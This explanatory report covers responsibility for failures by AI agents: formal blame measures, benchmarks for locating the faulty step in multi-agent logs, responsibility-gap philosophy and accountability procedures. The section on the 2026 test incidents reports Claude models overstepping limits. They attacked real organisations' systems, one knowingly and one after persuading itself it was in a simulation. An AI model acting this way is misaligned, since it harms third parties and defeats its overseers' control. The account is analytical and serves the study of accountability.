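Finding the smallest number of changes that would make an act decisive can require searching a vast number of combinations. Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating a degree of responsibility is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of those. Baier and colleagues' definitions are easier in one respect, since a computer can check whether a given group is responsible in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree. But the tree can be very large, with about a million endings if 20 agents each make one yes-or-no choice.

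Exact Shapley shares are even harder to compute, because the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. Five agents form 32 groups, including the empty one, and 20 form about a million. Mu and Najib show that their version can be computed with a modest amount of memory, but the computation still goes through the groups one by one and could take a very long time. This difficulty matters little in most disputes, which involve only a handful of parties. For larger teams, an investigator could estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents can join a group.

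Missing information is probably the bigger obstacle. Parker and colleagues note that assigning responsibility requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. They call this a very strong demand, particularly when some of the agents are people. A deployer can rerun its own software to see what it would have done, but usually can't find this out for the airline's agent or the client who postponed the meeting. Applying these ideas to the logs of real agents therefore requires a substitute for this knowledge.

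### Whoever builds the model shapes the answer

The most serious objection is that an agent's degree of responsibility depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, it is 1, but it returns to 1/2 if the modeller rules out as unrealistic any case in which Billy's accurate throw misses.

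Software makes this problem worse, because a developer decides how to divide a system into agents. Suppose the developer of agent A, which had a forward share of 2/3, replaces it with two agents. One drafts the direct purchase and the other sends it, so either can stop it. Preventing the purchase now requires one of these two agents and one of B and C. All four agents have the same power, so each has a share of 1/4. The developer's two agents have a combined share of 1/2, down from 2/3, although together they do exactly what A did.

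Each causal share also depends on who counts as a participant. If the client who postponed the Lisbon meeting is included, four people or agents could each have prevented the loss, and each share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The but-for test gives no basis for leaving the client out. Most people would do so because clients are entitled to postpone meetings, which is a judgement about duties.

Halpern adds norms to the causal model by ranking some situations as more normal than others. In one of his examples, a patient stays ill because nobody treats him. Any of a hundred doctors could have treated him, but the hospital had assigned only one. If it is normal for doctors to treat their own patients and not other people's, only the assigned doctor's failure counts as a cause. Norms can come from law, contracts or custom. Halpern concedes that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom, since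 a suitable ranking can rule out any cause.

Another option is to assess responsibility by agents' duties, without considering causes. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a formal language for contracts between two agents. In its example, two factory robots must lift each package together. If one tries to lift and the other doesn't, the second has broken its obligation and gets another chance. If it fails again, it has violated the contract. This approach would work well for the Lisbon ticket if a contract had required the airline's agent to state the refund conditions. Without such a contract, somebody would have to decide afterwards what the agent's duties were.

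Halpern regards the dependence on a model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better, a question lawyers already argue about. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, since two parties who disagree about the client's role can at least see where they disagree. It is a weaker defence of any single number, especially one calculated by a company with an interest in the result. An investigator should repeat the calculation with several plausible models and rely on the ranking of the parties only if it stays the same.

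## Finding the faulty step in a team of language-model agents

Real logs rarely contain everything that the formal measures of responsibility require. Failure attribution is the narrower task of identifying which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step. Because some logs run to more than a hundred steps, researchers mostly try to get language models to do this task.

### The decisive error

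In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the definition that most later work uses. A step is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Let Δ(*i*) be 1 if correcting step *i* would have saved the task and 0 otherwise. The step at fault is then

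*i*\* = min { *i* : Δ(*i*) = 1 },

and the agent at fault is the one that acted at that step. This is the but-for test applied to single steps, with a rule for choosing between them.

Suppose the consultant asks for a refundable ticket to Lisbon for under €600, and five language-model agents share the work. Here is a made-up log:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it have saved the task? |
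|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for refundable fares under €600 | No error to correct |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds a €380 fare marked "no refunds" and a refundable one at €450 | No error to correct |
| 3 | Comparer | Reports that both are refundable and recommends the cheaper one | Yes |
| 4 | Buyer | Buys the €380 ticket | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | Tells the consultant that her ticket is refundable | No |

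The symptom appears at step 5, but correcting the message would only have given her an accurate description of the wrong ticket. At step 4, the buyer passed on the comparer's mistake from step 3. The buyer could have saved the task by checking the fare itself, so correcting either step would have worked. Step 3 is the decisive error because it came first.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the fault at the earliest step where failure becomes inevitable. Under this definition, a mistake remains recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. If the buyer was supposed to check the conditions before paying, the fault lies at step 4 rather than with the comparer. We can't identify the faulty step from the log alone, because the answer depends on what each agent's job was.

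### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. Fifty-eight runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 126 came from teams that a program had assembled. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, though they were unsure in 15% to 30% of cases.

The first results were poor. The best method for finding the agent at fault showed a model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time on average. A different method, which went through the log one step at a time, was best at finding the faulty step, but it was right 14.2% of the time. Logs from program-assembled teams average only about nine steps, and a random guess finds the faulty step in them 19% of the time.

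### Tracing an error back from its symptom

Newer methods break the problem into parts. One of them is EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. On the Lisbon log, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Find the symptom.** A language model lists what success requires, using only the consultant's request: a refundable ticket to Lisbon, under €600. It then looks through the last five steps for the one that answers the request. This is the writer's message, which describes a ticket that doesn't meet the requirements.
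2. **Build a graph.** The model draws an arrow from one step to another if the later step used the earlier one's output. The writer used the buyer's receipt, the buyer used the comparer's report, and the comparer used the searcher's results.
3. **Trace the error.** The program follows the arrows back from the symptom and drops any step that did not feed into it. The model then reads the remaining steps in order and notes where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. Here it enters at step 3 and spreads through step 4.
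4. **Screen the candidates.** The model picks at most two suspects from the graph, say steps 3 and 4. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress, and picks up to two more suspects from those.
5. **Imagine each repair.** For each suspect, the model judges whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. If more than one would, it prefers the step that introduced the error to those that passed it on. It therefore names the comparer at step 3.

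When Liao and colleagues removed the candidates found by tracing errors through the graph, accuracy on the Magentic-One steps fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. Removing the search for loops made little difference on those steps, but it cut accuracy on the program-assembled teams from 50% to 33%.

Knowing which agent used whose output is still not enough to find the faulty step, because an agent can receive correct information and misread it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent read this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The paper's method, also called BLADE, checks whether agents used their sources faithfully. This check improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of logs tested, while the graph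 alone gave mixed results.

In its last stage, EMFA uses a model to predict what would have happened. A more direct test is to correct the step and run the task again. *Dittany* (2026) describes a system called DoVer that does this. Chen and colleagues found that rerunning tasks raised step accuracy on their own benchmark from 30.3% to 33.3%. Reruns are expensive and not always possible. For example, a developer can't safely repeat a real payment, and a website may have changed since the failure.

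### Results in late 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to find the fault. The table compares their results on Who&When with those of EMFA and BLADE, all published in October 2026. The first two rows come from Liao and colleagues' comparison.

| Method and model | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Program-assembled teams: agent | Program-assembled teams: step |
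|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

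The best methods now identify the faulty agent about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time, and the faulty step between about 40% and just over half the time. That is a large improvement in about 18 months, but a developer who relied on the identified step would still often look in the wrong place.

Small differences in the table mean little because the test sets appear to be small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with sets of 28 and 63 runs, about half the benchmark, so Opus 4.8 leads on the Magentic-One steps with 11 correct answers out of 28.

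A newer model asked a plain question does about as well as an older model using an elaborate method. The elaborate methods may help less as models improve. EMFA raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs by nearly 28 points compared with showing it the whole log, but BLADE raised Jev's by only 7 points. Running EMFA with Opus 5 would be a fairer test of whether the method is still worth using.

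Mistakes made early in a task seem to be the hardest to find. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One logs, accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of the run and 52% for faults in the last third. They suggest that an early planning mistake may not become visible until something else fails much later.

### Scores on planted errors

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its builders take a successful run, insert a mistake at a chosen step and let the agents continue. They keep the run only if the task then fails (*ReCast*, 2026), so there is good evidence that the planted mistake caused the failure. BLADE found the exact step in 80.9% of the benchmark's Magentic-One runs.

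That score may overstate how well it would do on ordinary failures, because planted errors can be easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's words. On two of the benchmark's agent systems, it found the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found the error in only 58.8% of runs on the system where the classifier found it every time. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the mistakes are plain to see in the faulty steps or the method of planting them leaves traces in the wording.

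Xu and Gao showed that models trained on logs with planted errors can learn to detect side effects of the planting instead of the errors themselves. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. On a different benchmark, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural ones. A developer choosing a method should therefore give more weight to its results on natural failures, even though the labels for those failures are less certain.

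### Whether there is one right answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single faulty step. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who would have accepted writing code. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. One expert marked a step that another did not in up to about 60% of cases, depending on the pair compared. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% by just one.

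These figures don't quite measure disagreement about the decisive error, because the experts had to mark every wrong step. In the Lisbon log, one expert might mark steps 3, 4 and 5 and another only step 3. They would disagree about steps 4 and 5 but could still agree that step 3 was decisive.

Other studies suggest that people disagree about the exact step, though perhaps less than this. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators fuller records and measured agreement at 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which concerns physics reasoning by single models, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. They agreed on the first wrong step only 43% of the time, or 64% if answers one step apart counted as agreement.

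In and colleagues go further and claim that models scored low because of the benchmarks, not because they lacked ability. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them. They compared this ranking with the experts', using a score from 0 to 1 that gives the most credit for putting steps that many experts marked first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed team's logs and 0.79 on the other logs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

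The models were clearly much better than chance, but this doesn't establish the claim, because In and colleagues changed the logs, the task and the scoring together. They also did not report how often a model's single answer was right on their own logs. If it was right only 15% of the time there too, the new scoring would explain much of the apparent improvement.

Two other comparisons change fewer things at once. On the same Who&When labels, GPT-4o found about 5% to 7% of the faulty Magentic-One steps when asked directly, and Opus 4.8 found 39%. Bad labels can't explain that difference, so the older models must have been worse at the task, unless the newer ones had seen the public benchmark in training. Chen and colleagues kept the models the same and changed the logs. Step accuracy was 16% to 17% when the log showed only the agents' outputs, and 28% to 30% when it also included their inputs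 and set-up. The researchers estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably find the fault from the outputs alone.

In and colleagues are therefore partly right. Missing information in the benchmark, and probably some debatable labels, lowered the scores, but the models were also weak. Their practical advice, which is sounder than their diagnosis, is to collect answers from several models, preferably from different companies, and start with the steps that most of them flag. *SearchAuditor* (2026) makes a similar allowance by labelling a span of acceptable steps around the critical one.

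### From the faulty step to a repair

A correct attribution shows a developer where a repair would have worked. If the comparer misread the fare, the developer could change its instructions, or use ordinary code to copy the refund conditions straight to the buyer. But the decisive step isn't always the best place for the repair. Making the buyer check the conditions would catch this mistake and any the searcher makes. Attribution is cheap enough to run on every failure, since BLADE processed 1,228 logs for about $1.90.

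Finding the faulty step does not show which person should answer for the €380. The comparer is software, often the same model as the other agents with different instructions. The decisive error is at step 3 whether the developer wrote those instructions badly or the deployer removed a check before payment to save time.

The definition also covers only the team's own steps. If the airline's website had wrongly listed the €380 fare as refundable, every agent might have done its job properly, but a method that has to pick a faulty step would still pick one of the agents' steps.

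The diagnosis can also depend on the model used. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that experts agreed closely (0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect) about what kind of fault had caused software tasks to fail, but weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to defects in the task. A deployer using such a model to handle complaints might wrongly tell the consultant that her request had been unclear.

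## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

If a human assistant had bought the €380 ticket without reading the conditions, the consultant could fairly blame them. But a software agent can't feel guilty about the loss, and nobody at the company that built it told it to skip the conditions. Some philosophers conclude that in cases like this, there may be nobody she can fairly blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

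Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines act in ways that nobody who built or used them could control or foresee.
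3. So when such an action does harm, it is not fair to blame any person.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So for some harms, there is nobody to blame.

Matthias bases premise 1 on ordinary practice. People hold an operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer responsible for a defective one. But if a technician on Earth is controlling a Mars vehicle with a 20-minute radio delay and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

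His case for premise 2 is that some machines keep learning after they leave the factory. For example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting might cost a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the elevator has changed its own settings since it was sold. It learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable however well the programmers did their job.

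Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Unless the programmers were negligent, they are no more to blame than parents are for grown children who have left home. The commander accepted a risk, as one does when firing long-range artillery, but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to be blamed.

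Matthias thought that society could not give up learning machines and would need a new way to handle responsibility for them. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

The comparison with child soldiers may count against premise 2. Most people would blame a commander who armed children and sent them into a village, and the commander's lack of control over them would make that decision worse.

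### The problem of many hands

People had trouble assigning blame in large organisations long before machines could learn. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, and none of them contributes or knows enough to deserve the blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes how an automated car could crash without anyone being fairly to blame. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third supplies the machine learning. Other drivers provide data, and several agencies set standards and license drivers. After a crash, each of them may have a reasonable excuse.

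One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the people involved could have prevented the harm by pooling their knowledge and working together. If so, it is a problem of many hands, and better organisation could fix it. If they still could not have foreseen the harm, it is the gap that Matthias describes, which could arise even if one person designed, built and operated the machine. The lost fare is closer to many hands, since the airline knew the conditions and the consultant knew that her meeting might move.

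### Risks that people choose to take

The most direct reply to the argument is that people are responsible for the risks they knowingly create. A drunk driver can't foresee whether they will hit anyone, but they are still to blame if they do. Similarly, a company that sells an AI travel agent knowing that it sometimes fails to check the fare conditions can't claim that a customer's lost fare was unforeseeable.

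Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He argues that knowing how often elevators go wrong does not help assign responsibility, because it does not guarantee against any particular error. But this standard would also excuse the drunk driver. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. It is different only if people can be blamed for the machine's particular action but not for deciding to let it act.

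This reply shows that premise 2 applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It often doesn't apply to language-model agents, because their model usually stays fixed after release, so a developer can test it thousands of times beforehand. But tests can't cover everything an agent will read, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions.

Some harms happen despite proper precautions, and nobody could reasonably have expected them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for these, and point out that the same is true when a well-built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what precautions a bridge needs, but nobody has settled which ones AI needs. They also don't want engineers to settle this alone, since experts may honestly believe they did all they could when the public would reasonably disagree.

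Another reply is that someone can take responsibility without being at fault, as a parent does by paying for a window their child broke. Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The victims would then have someone to demand answers from. But if premise 1 is true, the officer would still not deserve blame for the weapon's actions, unless agreeing to deploy it was reckless. The arrangement also needs real consent, because otherwise a company could pay a junior employee to be its scapegoat.

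### Companies and machines as responsible agents

The philosopher Christian List argued in 2021 that people already hold some non-human agents responsible, namely companies and other organised groups. A company can have goals, weigh evidence and make decisions that no single employee would have made. If it can also understand moral reasons and act on them, it can be responsible in its own right. This helps with the problem of many hands, because a company can be to blame for a careless process even if every employee did as they were told.

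List thinks an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, which would make premise 4 false for that system. He suggests allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

The comparison with companies has limits. A company's decisions affect people who can feel ashamed, lose money and change how they work. A machine might reason well about right and wrong but have nothing to lose, so blaming it could be pointless except to correct it. Sparrow would say that such correction is not punishment. List's reply to premise 4 therefore depends on whether blame requires the ability to suffer, or only the ability to understand and respond to moral reasons.

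### Whether the gap is new, or always bad

In 2021, Daniel Tigard argued that technology has not created a responsibility gap. In his view, holding someone responsible includes practices such as judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing sanctions, and people adapt these practices to whomever they are dealing with. Parents correct small children without thinking them fully blameworthy, and people can object to a machine's behaviour and correct it in a similar way.

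This is a good description of what people do, but it mostly doesn't address the argument. Premise 4 is about whether a machine can deserve blame, and retraining a travel agent doesn't show that it deserved any. Tigard's reply works better against Matthias's larger claim that the gap threatens society's whole moral framework, because people can still demand explanations and repairs when nobody deserves blame.

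John Danaher accepts the argument that there are responsibility gaps, but he argues that some of them are welcome. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. The person who decides may carry the guilt for years. If a machine chose instead, nobody would have to carry that guilt.

The drawback of this relief is that the patient's family may want a person to answer for the decision. The guilt may also move to whoever chooses the machine's criteria. Danaher's argument does not help the consultant, because the consultant's agent could have avoided the loss by reading a web page.

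### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this debate is too narrow because it is mostly about blame. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap in the numbered argument.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to give the patient reasons for it.
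- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software that made the decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would repay the consultant without giving her an explanation, and might make the developer less motivated to fix the agent. Explainable software might let her see why the agent chose the fare, but only after she had lost the money.

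They propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", an idea that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It has two conditions. Tracking requires the whole system, including the people and organisations in it, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is capable of fulfilling the role.

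This proposal would prevent many responsibility gaps by making premise 2 false in advance. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable, and has the training to judge when to use it, can fairly be blamed for deploying it. But the proposal leaves open whose reasons are relevant, which is the main question when an agent's user and a third party want different things. Tracing could also fail in practice if a company gives someone a training course and a job title but no power to stop the system.

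### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame someone who had little control over a failure. She calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night, and they put the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when doing so was hardest.

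Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber test car that hit a pedestrian while driving itself, after its sensing system failed. They criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow idea of control. Prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat, but not Uber. The operator had been looking at a phone, so some blame was fair. But Uber had given the operator the job of watching a car that could mostly drive itself, and people find it very hard to stay alert in such jobs.

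Elish's worry is compatible with the argument for a gap. Blame requires control, which is also why it is unfair to blame the pilots for everything. The two problems may also make each other worse. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, angry people may look for a scapegoat, and the operator is the easiest to find.

Agents that ask for approval could put their users in the same position. If the consultant clicks "approve" on a €380 fare and the request doesn't mention refunds, the deployer can say that the purchase was her decision, even though she didn't have the information she needed to make it.

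### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Another company, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts asked each model to find a hidden piece of data and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered the first three incidents, neither company knew this.

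The table applies each view to the developer (Anthropic), the tester (Irregular) and the models. Danaher's view is missing because no tragic choice was involved.

| View | Developer | Tester | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame needs control and foresight (Matthias, Sparrow) | Only for careless preparation | Only for careless preparation | No |
| People answer for risks they knowingly create | Yes | Yes | No |
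| Someone can take responsibility without fault | If it accepts | If it accepts | No |
| Groups and machines can be responsible (List) | Yes, as a company | Yes, as a company | Only if it can understand and act on moral reasons |
| There is no new gap (Tigard) | Must explain and repair | Must explain and repair | Others can correct it |
| Meaningful human control | Yes, if it left nobody who understood the set-up | Yes, for the same reason | No |

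Anthropic could not have predicted exactly what its models would do, but the kind of harm was foreseeable. It was testing whether they could break into computers, with the usual safeguards off, as is normal in such tests. It had also seen milder forms of the same recklessness before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Uncertainty about what the models could do is a poor excuse for not containing them carefully, because it was a reason to do so.

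Irregular built that environment. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes to human oversight. Irregular also says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. This explains why they were hard to spot in the logs, but a simple check could have revealed the open connection before any model started work. Together, the two companies could have prevented the harm, so this looks much more like a problem of many hands than an unavoidable responsibility gap.

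It is harder to judge whether the models themselves can be blamed. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published one. When Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, but it did so much less often in reruns that suggested the attack was unauthorised. The models therefore responded to some moral reasons, but too unreliably to be convincing examples of List's responsible machines.

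Anthropic changed its account of the causes. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September it said that judgment had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and it found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. These faults do not clear Anthropic, because it trained the models. If anything, Anthropic bears a larger share of the responsibility under the September account, since the July account put more weight on a mistake in Irregular's environment.

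Anthropic also said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was accepting forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent a repeat, but by saying "as if" it stopped short of accepting all the blame. Elish's worry would apply if either company blamed the engineer who chose the fictional name or left the connection open. Neither has publicly named an engineer, and one mistake should not have been enough to let a model attack a stranger's computers.

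### Whom people blame

Psychologists have studied whom people blame when a person and a machine both contribute to a harm, with mixed results. Studies of self-driving cars have found that people blame the system more than the human. But in a study set in agriculture, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with 689 recruits from the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which somebody lost money because a human, an AI or both had hacked bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings did not have to add up to 100. These are the average blame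 ratings from the second and third experiments:

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks banks for money | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack banks, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and the human chooses to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

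When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. When one party chose hacking on its own, they blamed that party more, but they gave a human who did this a blame rating of 94 and an AI a rating of 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction.

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of a safety test or never done one. Participants saw the developer as an important cause in both cases, and rated the human user as less of a cause than when the story had no developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This suggests that people who blame an AI are not just using it as a stand-in for its developer.

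The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the human only asked for money, the human's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the human had done the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were recruited separately and their average ages were about 38 and 45.

These ratings matter in practice because judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes. They also suggest that people will usually find somebody to blame. But the argument for a gap is that blaming anyone would be unfair in some cases, which can be true even if people still do it. Carro and Lagnado describe their own approach as descriptive, not normative.

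Some of the ratings are also hard to defend. Participants gave the user a blame rating of 49 even when the AI had chosen both the goal and the method. If the drop from 50 to 28 is real, a company could make its customers look less blameworthy by describing its agent as two components. A developer can similarly change the formal shares of responsibility by splitting one agent into two. The user's conduct would be the same under either description, so at least one of the two ratings must be wrong about how much blame the user deserves.

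## Accountability as a procedure between agents and people

The consultant still wants somebody to explain the lost fare and put it right, whoever deserves the blame. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it, and it gives her a procedure for this. Governments have long used such procedures. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An official who lost the vote could be tried by a jury and exiled or put to death.

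Cranefield and Oren ask what software agents would need in order to take part in such a procedure, both giving accounts and demanding them. They take its three phases from Thomas Schillemans, who reviewed research on public accountability:

1. Information: the account-giver reports what it did and how well it went.
2. Debate: the account-taker asks for more, and the account-giver answers and defends its conduct.
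3. Judgement: the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

In the Lisbon case, the agent might report that it bought the cheapest fare arriving on time. The consultant asks whether it checked the refund conditions, it admits that it didn't, and she concludes that it should have. She then has four kinds of remedy to choose from, which Cranefield and Oren take from a paper that Elizabeth Gibbons wrote for UNICEF:

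- Redress, the most common, corrects the failure or achieves the intended result another way. The airline could move her ticket to the new date.
- A sanction penalises the responsible party. She could stop using the agent.
- Compensation pays for the harm, here €380.
- A guarantee against repetition changes the rules, training or monitoring. The deployer could make the agent check the fare conditions before every payment.

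### Questioning two robots after an earthquake

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the procedure with a fictional relief operation in which a human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries. One robot, S1, has to take supplies to a zone where another, C3, is rescuing casualties. The routes are narrow and S1 is blocking the rescue, so it agrees to a detour that will delay it by an hour. On the way it meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. A third robot has to come and clear the obstacle, which takes several more hours, and the wounded get much worse.

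The operator asks S1 for an account, and S1 sends its planned path. When the operator asks why S1 didn't take a more direct route, S1 replies that C3 was in the way. C3 explains that it was carrying out an urgent rescue, and the operator accepts this. The operator then asks why S1 didn't request a special mapping flight. S1 replies that a rule allows such requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. Its mission met the priority requirement, but its map was only two hours old.

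Both robots had followed their rules, so the operator changes the rules to let a robot request a flight if its map is an hour old. The operator also sends a large drone with the missing supplies and orders more frequent mapping for the next week, which the drones can manage only by postponing maintenance checks. The delivery is redress, and the other two measures should keep this from happening again.

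The next day, a mapping drone loses power in the cold and crashes. The operator's supervisor finds that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country, and the operator changes the check for every drone. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working, and the supervisor traces the failure to the postponed maintenance. The operator had not asked a technician what postponing it would do, and a new rule now requires asking.

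The supervisor would have missed the operator's decision by looking for a faulty step only in the drones' actions. But the story is an easy case, because the robots tell the truth and remember what matters. The operator can also question all of them and rewrite their rules, while the consultant has no such power over the airline's agent.

### Who may demand an account

Someone who can't give orders needs another basis for demanding an explanation. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) base accountability on the parties' legitimate expectations of each other. For example, someone who accepts a meeting invitation is accountable to the organiser for turning up. The invitee can still stay away, but the organiser may then ask why.

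In a later paper, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh write each expectation as a condition and a result. If the condition holds, a commitment requires the account-giver to bring about the result, while a prohibition requires it not to. The consultant would benefit if the airline committed to having its agent state the fare conditions correctly when a customer's agent asks about refunds. The parties to these commitments are people and organisations, so the airline would be accountable for its software's statements.

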